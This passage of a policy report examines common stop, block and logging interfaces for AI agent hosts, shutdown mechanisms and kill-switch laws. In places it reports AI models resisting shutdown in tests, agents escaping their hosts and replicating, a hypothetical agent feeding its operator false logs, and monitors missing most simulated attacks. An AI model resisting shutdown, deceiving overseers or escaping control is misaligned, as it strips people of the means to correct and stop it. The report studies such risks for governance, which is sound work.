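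A common "approve" command would have to trigger one of these. If it triggered "respond" for a tool that makes the payment itself, the model would receive the approval as the tool's result, and the payment would never be made. With "restart", a tool that only asks questions would probably ask the person the same question again. The right choice depends on how the developer wrote the tool, which a supervisor's software can't determine from outside.

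Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026), in *GENESIS*, encountered this variety while designing a system of agents for mobile-network research. They wanted it to work on several agent frameworks, and mapped its parts onto five: AutoGen, CrewAI, LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code. They judged hooks less portable than the system's other two building blocks, agents and reusable procedures, because each framework has its own events and its own rules for blocking an action. They based this judgement on design work, as they built the system on Claude Code and didn't measure what it would take to move it.

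The GENESIS design also suggests that a common interface is workable. It uses only five of Claude Code's hook events for monitoring, policy checks and audit. The most important one for blocking, which runs just before a tool call, has a close equivalent in both Strands and Microsoft's specification. A law that tried to list all of Claude Code's hook events would have been out of date within months, because there were 29 when Aghayev and colleagues wrote, 30 by Crosley's count on 1 July 2026, and 33 in Anthropic's documentation by November.

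### Competing drafts

Unlike Microsoft, Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets requirements for any system that checks agents' actions, whoever builds it. Such a system can be a gateway on the network, a component in the agent's code or a feature of the vendor's service. A monitor in the operating system can help, but it doesn't qualify alone because it can detect that a program has opened a connection but not whether the program is paying a supplier or reading the news.

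Errico's requirements for vendors of hosted agents come closest to the content of an interface mandate, because their customers can't install anything themselves. The vendor would have to:

- wait for the customer's decision before running any tool that has outside effects
- carry out that decision, whether it is to allow, deny, modify, hold for approval or defer
- send at least the tool's name, the operation, its inputs, the user and the session
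- let the customer export a record of each action
- offer a fail-closed setting for when the customer's checker doesn't answer.

AARM also limits how long an action can wait, which Khan's four rules did not. The system denies a deferred action by default if it times out, and it denies new actions once too many are waiting. Actions that don't depend on the deferred one should continue.

Each requirement comes with a test. For the first, a tester sets a rule against an action, has the agent attempt it, and checks that the action did not happen and that the system recorded the denial. The requirements still need work. One forbids any fail-open mode that skips the policy check, but the description of the in-code version lets the operator choose to fail open. Claude Code's hooks would meet the vendor rule on timeouts, because a company can set them to block, but would break the stricter requirement.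 Errico also has not defined the messages that host and checker would exchange, so two products could conform and still be unable to communicate.

A third draft, OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, has nearly the same name as Microsoft's and the same initials. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The security company Zenity developed the standard, which moved to OWASP in September 2026, according to Forkast. The launch announcement on Business Wire describes hooks at several moments for which Microsoft's draft has no dedicated point, including when an agent stores a memory or calls a subagent. The subagent hook would help a supervisor keep track of everything the accounts-payable agent has started.

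At launch the standard had three verdicts. Version 0.1.0 has five, as Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* sets out. Pillar contributed to the standard. The vocabularies now line up well:

| | Go ahead | Refuse | Change first | Ask a person | Wait for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | allow, warn | deny | transform | escalate | – |
| AARM | allow | deny | modify | step up | defer |
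| OWASP's standard | permit | deny | modify | ask | defer |
| Strands | proceed | deny, guide | transform | confirm | – |

A programmer could quickly translate one set of verdicts into another, but agreeing on when the host must request a verdict and what it must send would take longer.

### Cancelling work elsewhere, and common logs

A host can block its own agent's actions, but once a request has gone to another system, the host depends on the protocol between them. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Six, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another, including an agent at a different company.

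Under the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a host asks to cancel a request by sending the tool's server a notification. The server should stop, but it may ignore the notification if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. The server doesn't reply to notifications, so this exchange doesn't show whether an action, such as a payment, went through.

A2A handles cancellation better. In its 2025 version, the other company's host answers a cancellation request with the task's current status, or with an error if it can't cancel the task, but cancellation isn't guaranteed. The remote agent can pause its own task to ask for more information, but the company that sent the task has no command to pause it. Extending both protocols to support denying and modifying actions is on the roadmap for a later version of ACS, the standard now at OWASP.

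Logging is closer to being standardized because companies already use a common format, OpenTelemetry, to collect records from all kinds of software. Its conventions for generative AI include standard names for an agent's run and for each tool call. In late 2025, these conventions were still under development and left out the inputs to tool calls by default. OWASP's standard extends OpenTelemetry with more conventions for agents.

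Microsoft's toolkit also leaves prompts and tool inputs out of its telemetry by default, to keep secrets and personal data from spreading. An investigator could learn that the host denied a payment, and under which policy, but not the amount or the recipient. A mandate would have to balance privacy against investigators' need for such details, perhaps by requiring the host to keep the full record but routinely share only a redacted one.

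### How far the standards bodies have got

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative puts work on identity and authorization first. That work matters for a mandate because a host needs to know who is ordering a stop, but it doesn't specify what the stop does. According to Forkast, NIST, OWASP and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, are each writing rules for agents without formal coordination. Forkast still expects their work to fit together, but two specifications already share the initials ACS, which is a reason for doubt.

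Michalak has submitted a draft for a gateway between agents and their tools to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and submission doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. One threat Michalak lists is an agent that reaches a tool by a route the gateway doesn't cover.

In December 2026, a legislator would find few finished standards to cite. Microsoft's specification is a preview, AARM lacks a message format, OWASP's standard is an early version, and Michalak's text is a draft.

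### What could be standardised now

A common interface is technically feasible for part of the proposal. Two features are ready now: blocking a tool call before it runs and keeping a basic log. A common stop command is feasible if the law requires only limited guarantees about what it does. Safe pausing, rollback and control across hosts are not ready.

The case for requiring hosts to support blocking rests on how similar existing systems and drafts already are. Claude Code, Strands and all three drafts support pausing for a check before a tool call. The checks need much the same information, and their verdicts are easy to translate between systems. Hosts wouldn't need rebuilding either, because Microsoft's adapters plug into hooks that the frameworks already have. Genkit's interrupts would need more work, since they sit inside individual tools. A law would still have to settle which actions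 need a check, how long the pause can last and what happens when the checker fails. AARM shows that these policy choices can be written down and tested.

Hosts could agree now on a minimum log entry that records the action the agent proposed, the verdict, the result, and identifiers linking the entry to its session and to any subagent. A shared format would let one program read every host's log, but it would not stop a host from leaving entries out.

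Most products document some kind of stop, and a common stop command would be simple to define. However, its effect varies too much for a standard to guarantee, as Khan's tests showed. A standard could today require hosts to report accurately which of three outcomes applies: everything has stopped, specific listed actions are still running, or the status is unknown. A supervisor who learns that a payment is still in progress can at least call the bank.

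A safe pause is harder to standardize because hosts resume agents in different ways. Claude Code restores old messages, Strands reruns the interrupted step, and Genkit leaves the choice to the client. A standard could pick one of these, but many existing agents would then need rewriting, and some tools would repeat work they should do only once. The safe moment to pause also depends on the task. For example, a general interface cannot detect that a database migration is between batches unless the tool reports it.

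None of the verdict lists above includes rollback. It probably belongs in standards for particular tools, such as accounting software, where someone can specify what undoing an action means.

Control across companies is the furthest from being achieved. Errico lists coherent authorization and audit across several agents among the unsolved problems. A2A includes a cancel request, but few of the products in the index supported even that. Today, a common interface could at most carry the stop request and the reply between companies.

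## Whether the host is the right place for the duty

Hosts could soon offer common controls for blocking and logging, but other parties can interrupt an agent too. A bank can refuse its payment, the model's developer can cut off the host's access to the model, and a data centre can switch off the machine the agent runs on. Legislators have to decide whether hosts or one of these other parties should carry the duty, and what to do about agents that a duty on hosts would not cover.

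### Six places to interrupt an agent

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) is a review of shutdown mechanisms written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It sorts the mechanisms into levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. The owner of each level has technical control over the switch, and may not be the developer or owner of the AI system. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections among many.

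For the accounts-payable agent, the main options are:

| Level | Who holds the control | Narrowest practical action | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and power | Data centre operator; for grid power, the utility | Disconnect one chip | Every job on that chip, or the whole building if the power goes |
| Cloud | Cloud provider | Shut down one rented server | Anything else the company runs on it |
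| Model service | Model developer, or a firm that resells access | Refuse one customer's access key | The customer's other agents on the same key |
| Host | Whoever runs the host software | Refuse one payment, or pause one agent | Work that depends on that payment or agent |
| Network | Internet provider, or the company's own network staff | Block one address | Everyone else behind that address |
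| Tool or site | The bank, the ledger software, a supplier's website | Refuse one request, or freeze one account | The company's own use of that account |

Several proposals would make hardware controls faster or harder to evade. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests requiring each chip to receive a message every minute to keep running, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds limits on the connections between chips. These controls all act on computation, and a chip can't distinguish a fraudulent payment from a student's essay. A chip that runs a popular model may also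 be serving many customers at once.

How precisely a network or website can target an agent depends on what the agent's traffic reveals. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a website often sees only the intermediary, not the user behind it. If the site blocks a shared agent service, it blocks all of that service's customers. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes a newer technique that attaches a hashed user ID, a coded identifier for each user, so that a site can act against one account behind a shared agent. A bank can already act against a single customer, but when it freezes the company's account, the agent can still email suppliers and alter the ledger.

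### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

People often assume that someone could always pull the plug. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined that assumption for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They arrange the responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials.
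3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the facility off.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. The paper calls it "at best a weak backstop" and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do it quickly. Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away, as Heatmap News explains in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court could eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

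Even a prompt order to cut grid power might not work, because data centres can keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent events. In October 2026 a US emergency order authorised a power distributor to direct large customers onto their backup supplies if needed to prevent blackouts, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). The order would make little sense if those customers couldn't run without the grid. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the big training centres.

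Colgan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving the firm false logs. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials.

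The analysis covers only US law and a moderate emergency. In a catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Even if the law allowed it, cutting the power would probably fail against an agent that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order. The hypothetical case also shows a weakness in relying on the host, because the mid-sized firm running the agent would have to offer a stop command under the proposed mandate but sees no reason to use one.

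### What the host can do that others can't

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) sets four conditions for applying a control while an agent is running: someone can observe the relevant event in advance, the rule is clear enough to apply, the business can tolerate the intervention, and a later review would come too late. A $90,000 payment to a new bank account meets all four. The paper usually places such controls in the orchestrator, the part of the host that directs the agent's work, or at the point where the host sends out tool calls.

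The host also has the history needed to catch a harmful sequence of permitted actions. In Tallam's example, an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the company. A network filter detects only the message, and the file store records only the file being opened, but the host has a record of both. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) similarly criticises safety filters that run outside the agent's loop, because they can't track the agent's behaviour over a longer period.

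The host can leave some enforcement to other systems. In Tallam's architecture, one component judges the action with the full context, and the company's existing network, identity, device and data systems carry out the decision. If the host decides to stop the accounts-payable agent, for example, the identity system can cancel the agent's login while the network blocks its connection to the bank.

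Control over credentials gives the host another advantage. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Supervisors need this choice of scope so that a company can, for example, stop paying invoices without shutting down its sales agent. After a halt, the switch blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios, but this is a vendor's claim.

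The model service is the closest alternative to the host for this duty. It receives the prompts and can refuse one customer's key without withdrawing the model from everyone. However, it can't cancel a tool call that the host has already started, revoke the company's bank credentials or correct the ledger. The host might also switch to another model. For an ordinary malfunction, the host is the better choice.

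The host can't provide all the necessary oversight, though. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies expected to oversee an agent under the EU's AI Act will probably lack information they need about the underlying model. The accompanying code of practice for model developers doesn't discuss emergency stops at the model level. A host can refuse a payment without understanding the model, but it needs to know how the model tends to fail before it can choose sensible alarm thresholds. A duty on hosts would therefore work better if developers also had to disclose that information.

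In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The control must therefore sit outside the agent's reach. In a Princeton thesis, Forzani (2026) argues that software safeguards share a layer with the model they constrain, and proposes a hardware switch that an external monitor triggers. This objection is strong when the agent can change the host's own files, as might happen on a poorly configured laptop. It is weaker when a service keeps its controls on separate machines, because the model can act only through the tools the host gives it. A mandate should require that separation for the stop command, the settings and the action log.

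### Open-source hosts and hosts abroad

Legislators could sensibly limit the duty to firms that run hosts commercially for customers, since anyone who runs an open-source host can remove its controls, and the project that published the code may never know. The duty would then cover the platforms where customers most need the vendor's help because they can't reach the machine themselves, and it would exempt hobbyists and volunteer projects.

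The limit would leave a large gap. A company that moved its accounts-payable agent from a hosted platform to open-source software on a rented server would fall outside the mandate, even though the agent would pay the same invoices. If compliance were expensive, vendors might encourage the move by selling software for customers to run themselves. Extending the duty to every business that runs its own host would close this gap, but a regulator would then have to supervise thousands of firms instead of a few dozen vendors.

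Model services could refuse to serve hosts that lack the standard interfaces, which would put pressure on hosts the law doesn't cover directly. Anthropic showed in 2026 that a service can treat outside hosts differently, although it did so for billing reasons, not safety. From 4 April, subscribers to its Pro and Max plans could no longer use their plan's allowance through outside hosts such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. They had to pay separately, and some faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web (2026).

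Axios reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) that in May Anthropic restored support for outside hosts on its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit, while OpenAI courted Anthropic's heaviest users. A model service that refuses hosts when its rivals don't therefore risks losing customers to them. A law binding every model service would reduce that risk, but it couldn't affect a host that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware. It would also give a few large model companies, several of which sell hosts themselves, a say in which competing hosts could operate.

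A service can refuse non-conforming hosts only if it can recognise them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, found that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but that self-run agents have no comparable issuer. They compare this with the early web, before Let's Encrypt made website certificates nearly universal by issuing them free and automatically. Nobody yet issues certificates for agents this way. A certificate would also have to show that the host still had its controls, because a user could obtain one and then change the code.

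Foreign hosts are a smaller problem if they sell to domestic customers, since the law can make conformity a condition of sale. A foreign host with no local customers is harder to reach, even if its agent uses local websites every day. Those websites could block the agent wherever its host was based. Parvez (2026) reports in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites already block agents, occasionally because they mistake the agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk.

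Such refusals would seriously inconvenience ordinary users. Every mistaken block would stop a legitimate purchase or booking, and small hosts without a recognised certificate might lose access to much of the web. User identifiers would make the blocks more precise but could make people easier to track. Agents could also evade the blocks. Reid and colleagues note that an undeclared agent can use the pages meant for people, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles that sites use to tell agents from people.

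Websites may also get less help from the courts than they expected. Rijo (2026) reported in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* that in September 2026 a US appeals court threw out an injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. The court ruled that the user is the one accessing the site. The case concerned a hacking claim, so the ruling doesn't obviously prevent a site from blocking an agent by technical means. But a law that relied on websites to refuse agents would need to give them a clear right to do so.

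### Agents that leave their host

An agent has left its host when it keeps acting from machines the host doesn't control. The host's stop command then ends only the part still running on the host. Reid and colleagues describe the extreme case as rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. On the open internet, no one has the authority to shut down all the copies.

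How much this matters depends on where the model runs. If the escaped software still has to call a commercial model service, that service can cut it off. If it has its own copy of the model, defenders have to find the machines running it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

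The best time to use a host's controls is before the agent leaves. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many agents can run, how much computing power they can use and how much they can spend in total. Monitoring may also give some warning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that when the system raises an alarm, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

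Warnings are unreliable. In Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, monitors faced each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. They missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Strict limits and automatic pauses will sometimes stop a legitimate month-end payment run. Credentials that expire quickly would restrict an escaped agent, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

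Some harmful activity may span several hosts. Tomašev and colleagues describe groups of specialised agents that can together do things none could do alone, and warn that centralised oversight of such groups may not be possible. If one host stops its agent, another agent may take over the task, so halting the group would require several hosts to act together. Stock exchange circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, are a model for this. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought agent operators together to build an equivalent, and that an operator who triggered a wide halt might lack legal protection for the disruption.

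### Operators who want the harm

An interface gives little protection against the person who controls it. Even if the stop command is standard, a criminal who runs an agent to defraud companies can remove it, ignore it, or have the host reply that the agent has stopped when it hasn't.

Stopping a criminal operator requires measures outside the host. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to misuse of a commercial model by blocking internet addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking particular hosts or disconnecting chips. A fraud victim's bank can also refuse transfers. These measures don't need the operator's cooperation, but they affect more bystanders than a pause at the host, and the criminal can open new accounts. The case for a mandate on hosts should therefore rest mainly on accidents and malfunctions, where the operator would want the agent to stop.

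Even an honest operator may hesitate to shut a system down. Vermeer argues that companies have weak incentives to use a kill switch because a shutdown is disruptive and can put them behind competitors. A separate supervisor with access to the controls could help, but the law would have to specify who may order a shutdown.

Whoever orders a shutdown also has to know where to send the order. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person needs to find out: where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that control, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A commercial host could answer most of these questions in advance by publishing its stop interface and a contact who is always on duty. If the agent were running on an unknown machine, investigators would have to start by finding out where the incident comes from.

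## What laws and bills now require

Legislators have moved quickly on AI "kill switches", but have mostly targeted the developers of the largest models. None of the main measures in the United States, the European Union, Singapore or China requires agent hosts to obey a common set of commands. The measures differ in whom they bind, what those parties must be able to do, whether they specify an interface, and who may order the use of the control.

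### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would bind

No federal law requires American developers to be able to shut down their models, as the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) points out. Even without such a law, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of export law.

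Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a dedicated power instead. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the text Lieu published, dated 13 July.

The bill would bind a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
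- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud computing prices. Because the threshold is in dollars, which systems are covered can change without anyone amending the law. If the government used current prices and those prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing to train would fall below the threshold.

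The first condition could cover some hosts, because an agent platform is a system that incorporates a model. HubSpot probably meets the first two conditions, because its hosted Breeze agents use OpenAI's models. It would be bound only if it earned $500 million from that technology, and the text has no rule for dividing revenue from a product that is only partly AI. OpenAI and the largest cloud companies are much more likely to qualify.

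The bill would not cover most hosts outside those companies. Someone who runs Codex on a laptop isn't offering a service to anyone, although the bill would bind OpenAI as the model's supplier. A company that runs an open-source agent on a downloaded model for its own accounts doesn't offer the technology to a third party either. The bill also exempts anyone who operates or provides the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

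The secretary of homeland security would update the definitions that set this coverage by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, weighing national security, the systems' capabilities and the burden on small businesses. The secretary could therefore cover more hosts, or fewer, without a new act of Congress.

### What those companies would have to be able to do

Each covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), terminate users' access, shut the technology down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk.

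These are controls over access to a model. If OpenAI suspended the account behind a company's accounts-payable agent, the agent would receive no further instructions, but work already under way could still finish. The bill doesn't require anyone to save the agent's state so that it can resume later, block an individual payment, or log the agent's actions. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its telemetry, but only once the government issues an order.

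The bill also lists gentler measures, which the secretary must consider when writing the rule:

- slowing the model's output, or limiting users' access or the computing power available to it
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

Lieu's office says the bill would require the ability to throttle a system, but the text only requires the secretary to consider mandating it. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to addressing the problem of a safe state, and it concerns power grids and hospitals more than half-finished ledger entries.

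The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days. These standards could specify an interface, but they would be voluntary. The binding rule is due after only 90 days, so companies might have to build their shutdown controls before the government publishes any guidance on how the controls should work.

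H.R. 9917 therefore mandates a capability. A company could satisfy it with a private console or a script that only its own engineers can use. Neither a customer's finance controller nor a monitoring program the customer bought from another vendor would gain any new commands.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

The secretary could order a covered company to act after determining, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The action must be proportionate to the incident. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Three other kinds have no such threshold: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that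 its developer or operator didn't intend. Events during structured testing don't count as covered incidents.

Loss of control could cover many kinds of behaviour. One of the bill's examples is a system that alters operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation. An accounts-payable agent that raised its own approval limit from $1,000 to $10,000 would fit that description, although a proportionate response would presumably be modest.

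After receiving an order, the company would notify the affected operators and users as far as practicable, carry out the order and confirm that it had done so. The department would then verify this through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. But the bill doesn't require a company to demonstrate a working shutdown before an emergency. It also sets no deadline for halting the system, and requires only that the company take its follow-up steps "as soon as practicable".

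A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. So an order could keep a system offline for some time before a judge reviewed it.

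The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for breaching the provisions on emergency orders. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, the maximum fine would equal a year's covered revenue after 250 days of an ordinary violation or 25 days of breaching the emergency-order provisions.

A clause near the end weakens this somewhat. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The false cancellation reports that Khan found suggest that such defects are common, so some allowance for them is reasonable. But read literally, the clause would also excuse a failed shutdown during a real emergency, as long as the company fixed the defect in time.

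### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected because it would cause further delay.

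A program that only checks a prescription and displays a warning takes no action that anyone needs to interrupt. A duty limited to hosts whose agents can act on other systems would exclude that program, but a duty on all advanced models might cover it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to an interface mandate because it covers agents rather than large models and would produce common standards. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), it would direct NIST to develop national standards and guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant and revoke their access. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsored the bill. But the bill places the duty on NIST, and a standard that hosts are free to ignore would leave them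 in much the same position as Microsoft's specification does. Revoking access is also only part of stopping an agent.

Senate negotiators have also worked on a wider bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could undo any that California passes.

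Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argues that AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being switched off, and that policymakers should require monitoring rather than shutdown controls. His objection is to planning around runaway AI, so it is less relevant to controls at the host, which would usually be used to stop an agent from making an ordinary mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.

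None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, though Giella notes that AI is one of the few policy areas with support in both parties. H.R. 9917 has a sponsor from each party, so it is probably among the bills more likely to be reintroduced.

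### California's order and recommendations

California has moved further than Congress, but it hasn't yet required a shutdown control. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have required a kill switch.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026. The opening clauses of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cite AI agents that worked, alone or together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the recommendations had to cover how to require a kill switch, have outsiders evaluate AI systems and verify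 companies' safety frameworks, and make companies report a range of loss-of-control incidents. The order itself imposed no shutdown duty on companies.

The state published the recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
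- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified protocols for shutting down their models if necessary.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The word "verified" goes beyond H.R. 9917, which does not require anyone to check a shutdown control until after an emergency order. California has the beginnings of a system for checking. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

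"All AI companies" could include agent hosts, but the shutdown protocols apply to companies' models, and a host that uses another firm's model might have none of its own to shut down. The state's summary doesn't mention a common interface, pausing an agent or blocking an action, so this is also a capability mandate.

The recommendations are not binding without legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The obvious time to add duties for hosts would be when that legislation is drafted.

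### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers in more detail how people control a system while it runs. Its duties depend on the system's purpose, and most of the relevant ones apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or operate critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so these duties wouldn't normally apply to the accounts-payable agent. They would apply to an agent that ranked applicants for a job in the accounts department.

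Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and it sets no common format. It also doesn't require anyone to keep a record separate from the system's own, so it does little to address incomplete logs.

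Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with suitable "human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
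- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item describes almost exactly the stop that the accounts-payable agent needs. But the Act doesn't define a safe state for software, or specify whether an agent halfway through updating a set of records should halt at once or finish the batch. A human-machine interface, such as a screen with a button, is for a person to use, so a provider could comply without accepting any command from a customer's monitoring software.

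Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or people's rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of this last duty. It would require companies to have a switch, but they would not have to use it until they received an order. National authorities in the EU can also require corrective action or have a system withdrawn from the market.

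These rules fit general-purpose agent platforms badly. Suppose a vendor sells agents for ordinary office work, and a customer sets one up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose. The customer would then have to provide a way to stop the agent on a host it doesn't run. The vendor must cooperate and give the technical access the customer needs, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so vendors have a reason to rule them out in their terms of service. A standard host interface would help this customer a good deal, since a way to stop the agent would already exist.

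The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Slow progress on standards was one of the main reasons. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that October they adopted special measures to speed up the work. One of their drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. It could define what a safe halt means in practice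 and even describe a common interface, though companies would remain free to comply in another way.

### Driverless machines

The most specific European rule on supervising autonomous systems concerns physical machines. The EU's machinery regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and includes requirements for autonomous mobile machinery sold in the EU, such as driverless tractors and warehouse robots that carry pallets.

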